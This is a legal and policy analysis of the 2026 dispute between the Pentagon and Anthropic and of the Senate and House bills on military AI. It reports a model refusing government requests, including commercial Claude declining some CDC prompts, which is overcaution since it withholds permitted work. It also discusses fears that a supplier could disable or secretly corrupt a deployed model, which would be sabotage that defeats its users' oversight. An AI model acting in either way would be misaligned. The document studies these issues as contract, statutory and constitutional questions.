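Neither side disputes most of the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

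The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into any contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

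Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

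At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Within hours, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

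Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers acts by "any person" and includes the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate". On 9 March Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

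On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The order (Lin, 2026) did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years. It first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute had reached the press, and it punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without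 speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe them, partly because Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

She also held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond beforehand. A hearing could have changed the outcome, because the memo rested on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence that it could. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version before delivering it.

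Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not open arguments over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, without discussing any. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic.

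Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She didn't decide whether the two exclusions were wise, and her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to accept them. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. If Hegseth had done no more than end the contract under its terms and hire OpenAI, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

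The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

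The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible on the statutes because only section 3252 requires an adversary. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims even though both designations arose from the same dispute and the same week of announcements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute, which in her view does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

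There is a practical case for the majority's reading, because a supply-chain law exists so that military systems work when troops need them, and a refusal by the software does the same damage whatever the supplier's reasons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. In one of them, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any of them as a supply-chain risk, and its choice would depend on which refusals it disliked.

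On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

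In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in that case since Lin made the injunction permanent. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work, while civilian agencies may buy it.

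### What the contract terms forbid

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The extracts OpenAI published from its agreement also include some limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon may not use them for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought.

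OpenAI's contract limit on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause adds little to the directive. OpenAI says the agreement is tied to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the contract's limit.

Anthropic's exclusion is stricter because it doesn't depend on what the Pentagon permits, but its scope is also unclear in places. A gun that shoots down missiles automatically is autonomous but seldom kills anyone, and the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't make clear whether Claude could help run one. The exclusion also allows most targeting work, as long as an officer approves each target that Claude proposes. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation,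 but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

A single case makes the surveillance terms easier to compare. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys the location records of two million American phones from a data broker. It asks a model to find everyone who attended any of three protests and work out where each of them sleeps. Phone apps collect such records for advertising, and government agencies have bought them without a warrant, on the theory that data on open sale doesn't require one.

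| Contract term | Does it forbid the search? |
|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Only if the law does, and government lawyers judge that first |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| OpenAI's original text | Probably not, if the office followed written procedures |
| OpenAI's amended text | Probably, because the office is tracking Americans deliberately |

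OpenAI's amended wording is arguably the clearest of the four on this example, since it mentions purchased data and Anthropic's short formula does not. The comparison reverses if the office searches the same two million records to find foreign agents. It could then call the Americans in the results incidental, and the words "intentional" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's wording would help it. Anthropic's exclusion depends on scale instead. One reason Amodei gave in his emails was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which a test of intent would allow.

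The word "mass" also has no numerical threshold. It surely covers two million phones and not one suspect's phone, but an engineer could not tell from the text whether it covers 500 phones near a naval base. The amended OpenAI text also opens by requiring consistency with applicable law. A government lawyer could argue that the whole sentence therefore only restates what the law already forbids, which would make the purchase permissible. Each of these terms is a standard, and the Pentagon, which knows how it is using the software, interprets it first.

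### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is not an elected official. A company that can forbid two lawful uses today could forbid more next year, and another company with different politics might refuse to help defend an ally. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) adds that a military cannot plan if a supplier it relies on for critical work reserves control over lawful operations.

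Michael testified in a written declaration to the court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander facing a drone attack can't reasonably do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, but even an offer to grant exceptions by telephone shows the problem with a limit when only the supplier can decide what it covers.

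Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's bans on these uses would seem to restrict the Pentagon little. The Pentagon could answer that the bans also discourage similar lawful work, because an analyst who can't tell where "mass surveillance" begins may avoid tasks that nobody meant to prohibit.

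Anthropic makes two separate arguments for its limits, one technical and one based on its values. On the technical side, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail. Manufacturers routinely give this kind of warning. An aircraft manual sets a maximum speed, for example, and pilots do not see that as the manufacturer taking command. But the technical argument gets weaker as models improve, and the Pentagon tests each new model itself before deploying it. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict the company's "deeply held values", so better test results might not have ended the dispute.

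The other argument is that the law is out of date. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For most of the history of surveillance law, following two million people would have taken a huge number of analysts, and that practical limit protected people whom the statutes did not. A model removes much of the need for analysts, but the statutes haven't changed. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can draw more from the same records.

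The Pentagon is right that a company is badly suited to making law. Anthropic could drop its exclusions at any time, or lose the business to a competitor that never had any, and the public would have no say in either. But that doesn't oblige a supplier to sell on whatever terms the government wants, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without blacklisting it. Allowing "any lawful use" also gives officials more discretion than the phrase suggests, because the executive branch's own lawyers may be the only ones who ever decide what is lawful on questions such as the use of purchased location data.

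### What a supplier can enforce

Even if the Pentagon had signed a contract with both exclusions, Anthropic would have had almost no way to find out about a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for military work as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic cannot see military users' prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company would have to learn of a violation from the press, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself.

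Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a classified system, it also cannot access, change or shut down that model. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to test and approve. Anthropic's leverage comes from being able to withhold the next model. The Pentagon would keep the old one, but it would quickly lose value as competitors released better ones. This is a serious threat to a customer that needs the best system available, but it takes months to have an effect and does nothing about misuse that has already happened.

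A lawsuit for breach of contract would be slow too. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov largely through other companies' platforms, so its contract might be with a contractor rather than the government. Standard federal contract terms usually require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending. If the Pentagon kept using the software after the license ended, federal law would generally limit Anthropic's remedy for copyright infringement to money. A judge could then make the Pentagon pay for an unauthorized search of Americans' movements but be unable to block further searches on copyright grounds.

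OpenAI tried to keep more technical control. It said that under its agreement, its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI manages the safety software, and cleared OpenAI employees stay involved. This could let OpenAI notice and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do on classified systems. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Whether he was right depends on how much of the classified work OpenAI's employees can see, which outsiders cannot check.

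The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it legally risky for a supplier to enforce limits through technical means. A supplier that writes a limit only into its contract cannot detect a breach. If it trains the limit into the model, the limit applies automatically, but the Pentagon may now treat that training as manipulation and exclude the supplier from military work. OpenAI has avoided this so far because the Pentagon accepts its terms, but the ruling gives it little protection if the Pentagon stops accepting them.

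The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Hegseth threatened to use the act but never did, so no court has decided whether it covers the terms on which a company supplies an AI model.

The government would have a fair argument that it does. The military already had Claude Gov, and the two exclusions were only contract terms, so an order to supply it without them would not have required Anthropic to build anything. Anthropic could reply that the regulations under the act let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The government would answer that Anthropic had negotiated special terms for the military, so the exclusions were not part of its regular terms.

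An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend. The same regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without those refusals would be a new product. Anthropic would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and won't output, an argument courts have barely considered. The government would also have the practical problem of relying in wartime on software that unwilling engineers had rebuilt under threat of prosecution.

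Anthropic held to its terms even though it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller supplier would probably have signed. Limits set by statute would not depend on a company's willingness to lose its largest customer. Within weeks of the blacklisting, senators were drafting bills to write similar limits into law.

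## The Senate's three prohibitions on military AI

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, two weeks after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Her bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States without a legal basis specific to them, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The surveillance and weapons bans resemble the limits Anthropic had tried to keep in its contracts. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included versions of all three bans in its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Congress had enacted neither bill by 5 December.

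### What the AI Guardrails Act forbids

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) is a few pages long and starts by endorsing rapid adoption of AI in the armed forces. A summary from Sen. Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act*, says the bans are needed because some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", however good the machines are. The nuclear and surveillance bans have no waiver.

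The weapons ban is narrower than the summary suggests. The summary says it covers lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement", but the bill forbids lethal force by such weapons only if "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" are missing. The bill doesn't define this standard, which comes from the Pentagon's own directive with supervision added. Horowitz reads the directive to mean that a commander who sends out a drone to find and destroy military vehicles has already exercised human judgment, so the bill would probably allow that drone.

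The reference to supervision might make some difference. Nobody can supervise a missile once jamming has cut its communications, so the bill could be read as banning such missiles. But "appropriate levels" applies to supervision as well as judgment, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the bill requires no supervision for such a missile.

All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons must be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". Because of the date, Congress would be adopting the directive as it stood that day, and later revisions would not change the law. Suppose Hegseth rewrote the directive so that vehicle-hunting drones no longer needed senior approval. An official who fielded one without approval would comply with the new directive but violate the statute. A stricter directive would cause no conflict, because the Pentagon may do more than the 2023 text requires.

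The bill would also preserve the 2023 directive's weak points, since a weapon fielded under the directive's waiver for "urgent military need" would arguably still be consistent with the directive. Michael wants the directive updated, but under the bill only Congress could relax any part of it.

### The waiver and its error-rate test

The secretary of defense may waive the weapons ban for a given system for up to one year and may renew the waiver without limit. The secretary cannot delegate the decision and must certify in writing to the defense committees that "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security" require it. Congress must receive notice within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, or of a major change to the system. The directive allows 30 days, but the bill's notice still comes after the decision.

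The secretary must also certify that the weapon is no more likely to do something "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people are to make a mistake, going by their recorded errors in the same kind of work and under the same kind of conditions.

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much testing this would take. Suppose trained operators make a mistake in 1 percent of engagements, and testers run the weapon *n* times without a failure. If the weapon's true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* faultless trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

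(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To bring the bound down to 1 percent, testers need about 300 faultless trials. One failure raises that to 473 trials, and two raise it to 628. If people make a mistake only once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 faultless trials to show that the weapon errs no more often.

Even a weapon with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the human rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. But the bill doesn't specify a confidence level. A secretary could run 30 trials without an error and report an observed error rate of zero, although so few trials could not rule out a true rate of almost 10 percent.

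The result also depends on the test conditions and on which people the testers choose for comparison. In early tests of Maven, Just Security reports, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, so a test in clear weather would be a poor guide to performance in a winter war. If the human error rate were 16 percent, as it was for those analysts, a weapon could meet the standard with 18 trials without an error. The Pentagon would choose the operators the weapon is compared with and keep the records of their mistakes.

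The test also does not measure harm to civilians. Suppose a commander orders drones to destroy every military truck in a district, and one drone hits a truck parked beside a crowded market. The strike counts as a success even if it kills a dozen shoppers, because the drone did what the commander intended. A human operator might have waited for the truck to move. The secretary's certification would reflect an error if the drone had mistaken a bus for a truck, but not the deaths at the market, although the law of armed conflict applies to both strikes.

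An equal error rate can also mean more errors in total. At a 1 percent error rate, a force that carries out 100 engagements a day makes about one mistake a day, and if automation lets it carry out 1,000, it makes about ten. Software mistakes are also less independent than human ones, because every drone running the same version has the same flaws.

The waiver has two other problems. The bill allows a waiver for formal development, but a weapon not yet developed has no realistic test results for the secretary to certify. More seriously, a secretary who considers the human judgment behind a weapon appropriate doesn't need a waiver, so using one would mean conceding that the weapon kills without appropriate human judgment. Few secretaries would concede that when they could adopt a generous view of what is appropriate, so the bill's most precise requirement might never be applied.

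### How the bans entered the defense bill

Democratic senators introduced several more bills on military AI in May and June. The committee drew mainly on one that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the resulting provisions into the base text of the defense bill, which the committee approved 18 to 9 on 10 June.

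*Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the three bans in section 1647. It omits Slotkin's waiver, and Just Security considers the committee's ban stronger for that reason. The improvement is small, because a secretary could always have avoided needing the waiver by calling the human judgment appropriate. Removing the waiver also eliminated the only comparison with human error rates. The committee dropped the word "supervision" from the weapons ban as well.

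The bans also begin with an exception for anything "provided in another statute". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act similarly prohibited electronic surveillance except as authorized by statute, and the Bush administration argued that Congress had authorized warrantless wiretapping when it voted in 2001 to use force against al-Qaeda. A future administration could argue that a vote for war authorizes uses of AI that the bans prohibit.

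### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The committee took its central phrase from Kelly's bill, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) say the bill is meant to keep authority over lethal force with people. Just Security found that, of the Senate bills, Kelly's came closest to defining meaningful human control.

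Section 1647 defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". The person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. This adds some content to the standard that the directive leaves undefined. For example, a commander who has never trained on a weapon could hardly claim to understand how it will behave.

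However, the requirement to be able to supervise or stop the weapon applies only "when appropriate given system design". The section's separate requirements for human intervention and manual control have the same qualification, and the Pentagon must meet them only "to the maximum extent practicable". If a manufacturer builds a drone without a radio link, the Pentagon could say that supervision is not appropriate to its design. The drone's designers would then decide how much control a commander should have.

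Another part of section 1647 is firmer than the directive. It requires the secretary to ensure that people exercise judgment and "consistently monitor" the weapons, so a design that merely allows judgment would no longer be enough. An officer who approved every target after two seconds would be much harder to defend under that wording, although the officer's lawyer could still dispute what "appropriate" means.

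The committee tried to define this word by creating two levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A failure poses little or no risk to human life or safety | A failure poses moderate to high risk to life or safety |
| AI capability, such as targeting software | A failure poses little or no risk to data or operational support | The software uses legally protected personal data, or a failure would severely affect its mission |

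The bill's two "appropriate levels of human judgment" are levels of risk. Neither level specifies what a person must check or for how long. They mainly affect testing, since the full testing requirements apply at Level 2 and only the relevant ones apply at Level 1. The levels for targeting software also leave out danger to civilians. A program that proposed the wrong buildings would probably reach Level 2 because it was failing at its mission, regardless of whether civilians lived in those buildings.

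### Reviews, records and incident reports

Section 1647 would put a version of the directive's senior review into law and start it earlier, before prototyping, which would close the directive's gap for prototypes. But the bill assigns the review to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering or anyone else the secretary designates, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The secretary would therefore need to persuade only one subordinate, instead of the three reviewers the directive requires.

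Approval would last three years and would extend to any "substantially similar variant" of the weapon. Covering variants makes sense for a new wing or battery but is risky for software, where a small change in code can greatly alter what a weapon attacks. The bill separately requires testing after changes.

The provisions on records could be more useful than the bans. The Pentagon would have to record target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. After a bad strike, an investigator could compare what the software recommended with what the operator did. The qualification "to the maximum extent practicable" applies here too, but logging is harder to dismiss as impracticable than fitting a missile with a radio.

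The bill would also create a central repository for failures and near misses. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The repository is modeled on aviation safety reporting, which in the United States encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by offering confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Such reporting is good for finding recurring faults but isn't designed to punish anyone. The bill doesn't list civilian casualties as a separate category of incident or require the Pentagon to publish the reports.

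Section 1653 is broader. It would require the secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. After any strike involving AI, the Pentagon would have to be able to name the people who made the decision. Exercises would also have to assess automation bias and test whether operators can question or override the software's recommendations. These requirements address the deference to machines seen in the experiments.

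But section 1653 requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", whereas Slotkin's bill refers to the directive as it stood on a fixed date. A secretary could therefore loosen the review process by issuing a new directive, and the looser process would satisfy the statute. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would remain in law because both sections repeat it, but the secretary would control most of the detail that gives it meaning.

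### Exceptions that could swallow the limits

Section 1647 exempts ten categories from its policy and review requirements, though not expressly from the three bans. Several exemptions are uncontroversial, such as those for supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles and missiles that home in on a target an operator has chosen. Another covers "systems that are not weapon systems", which creates a serious problem for targeting software.

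Elsewhere the section expressly applies to AI that helps to validate a target or supports the decision to attack it. Maven does this kind of work, and covering it would be a major advance on the directive. But Maven isn't a weapon, so the Pentagon could claim the exemption. The better reading is that the exemptions limit only the requirements for autonomous weapons, because the section introduces them as a list of such weapons. A court reading the section as a whole would probably agree, though it is less clear that a case would ever reach one.

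The section doesn't clearly cover earlier stages of targeting either. Software that analyzes months of phone and video data to suggest whom to investigate may influence a strike long before anyone validates the target. Just Security warns that AI may introduce errors at this stage that the person giving final approval will not catch.

A further clause limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A literal reading of the clause could cancel the ban on domestic surveillance, because software that tracks protesters is neither. To rely on that reading, the Pentagon would have to argue that Congress wrote a ban with no effect, which courts are reluctant to accept. The committee could remove the doubt by stating that the clause doesn't apply to the bans.

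Under the last of these clauses, nothing in the section may be read as preventing "the lawful use of military capabilities", or the rapid development and deployment of AI "in a national security crisis, miliary [sic] conflict, or war". The part on lawful use is circular, since a use that violates one of the bans is not lawful. The part on rapid deployment is more dangerous, because a secretary could rely on it to skip a review during any crisis. The clause doesn't require a certification, a time limit or notice to Congress, whereas Slotkin's waiver includes all three.

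The same clause describes the section as temporary, to last until the technology is mature enough to need less oversight. It sets no end date and doesn't specify who decides when the technology has reached that point. A fixed expiry date, of the kind Basumallik and colleagues recommend, would be clearer.

### The House version

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1524, proposed by Representative Sara Jacobs, requires an update of Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects the update must address, including human responsibility, testing, training and audits. Section 1502, which she also proposed, creates a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. The Arms Control Association describes the House text as sparer than the Senate's.

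The House wording is better on one point, because Section 1524 extends the directive to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. That plainly includes Maven, and it covers software used well before an officer validates a target.

| | AI Guardrails Act | Senate committee's bill | House bill, section 1524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Forbidden unless waived | Forbidden | Left to the updated directive |
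| Which directive applies | The January 2023 text | The current one or any successor | A new one, on subjects Congress lists |
| Targeting software | Outside the weapons ban | Partly covered, with a disputed exemption | Clearly covered |
| Who decides what is appropriate | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |

Combining the House bill's scope with the Senate bill's bans and record-keeping would be stronger than either bill alone. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts by legislators to check the Pentagon's power over policy. But the House bill is a weak check because the secretary could address every subject on its list and still choose permissive policies.

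### What would follow a breach

Neither Slotkin's bill nor the Senate committee's sections on autonomous weapons set a penalty for violating the bans, create a private right of action, or cut off money for a forbidden use. Congress would receive notices of waivers under Slotkin's bill and annual reports until 2037 under the committee's sections. Under both, legislators would depend on the Pentagon for most of their information.

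The committee wrote firmer limits elsewhere in the same defense bill. Section 1511 bars the Pentagon from spending any money on reducing the alert level of US intercontinental missiles. Section 1514 withholds 15 percent of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's office until the secretary delivers an overdue missile strategy. Congress could have used either method for AI. For example, it could have blocked spending on any autonomous weapon that lacked a signed review. An auditor could check for the signed review without deciding what level of human judgment was appropriate.

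An injured person could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. But that act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", which rules out most cases about strikes. Someone in the United States whom the Pentagon had tracked would have a better chance, but they might never find out about the tracking.

Breaking the bans wouldn't automatically lead to military discipline either. The committee's bans are addressed to the secretary, so an officer would usually be charged only for violating an order or regulation that put them into effect. Section 1653 requires regulations, and officers could be punished for breaching them if the secretary worded them more specifically than the directive.

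The testing requirements depend on the operational testing office, which Hegseth has already cut by about half. The committee makes the office's director responsible for confirming that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### The case for and against the Senate text

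Supporters want Congress to settle questions that the Pentagon and its suppliers have been settling between themselves. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, calls for robust limits in the final bill so that the Pentagon meets its safety, ethical and legal obligations. A statute would also address the Pentagon's complaint that an unelected company was deciding which lawful uses to allow. The Senate text also promotes the technology, making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

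Just Security argues that the bills rely on human judgment to protect civilians but do not secure the conditions for it. None of the Senate proposals establishes how much time or information an operator needs, or systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system. Kelly's bill would have made the Pentagon's civilian harm office a legal requirement, but sections 1647 and 1653 leave that out. The bills also do not address the pace of targeting. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of US and Israeli attacks in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day.

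A commander could instead object that the text adds too much process. Targeting software may change every few weeks, and a review before each new prototype could leave troops using an older, less accurate version, which would be worse for civilians too. The committee addressed this concern with broad exceptions and the wartime clause, but a short emergency waiver with prompt notice would have addressed it and weakened the limits less.

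On balance, the Senate text would improve on current law, mostly by requiring records and incident reports and by partially covering targeting software. The weapons ban adds little, because it forbids only what the Pentagon would already have to admit was inappropriate.

### The bill's position in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that House members voted down the rule for debating their bill and, on 13 July, let that defeat stand. They passed the bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the bill tracker BillTrack50 shows that on 23 July senators withdrew the motion to take up the bill. Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a single text.

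The main obstacles had little to do with AI. In November, Legal 500 identified total defense spending as the hardest issue, followed by how Congress should respond to the prospect of renewed military action against Iran. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders expected to release the final package within days. The package had not appeared by 5 December, so it was not yet known whether it would include the three bans, "ultimate human responsibility" or the House's instructions on the directive.

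Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century. If it fails to pass one before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse, along with Slotkin's, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and a large majority in the House in the next Congress. They could restore stricter wording in committee, but would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

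## Bills that use closed lists and fixed numbers

The autonomous weapons ban in the Senate committee's bill forbids only what the Pentagon itself would call inappropriate. Other proposals from 2026 depend on facts an outsider could check, such as whether a weapon is on a list, how many seconds an operator had, or whether a commander consulted a second source. The strictest, a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would ban autonomous weapons except for a few listed types. The wording of these proposals is clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it leaves more room for argument than one might expect.

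### Gillibrand's closed list

Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June without cosponsors, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Section 6 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would stop the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using any autonomous weapon outside four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
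- operator-supervised weapons that provide "local defense" of staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at military objects;
- "interception of surface-to-air missiles";
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against military objects.

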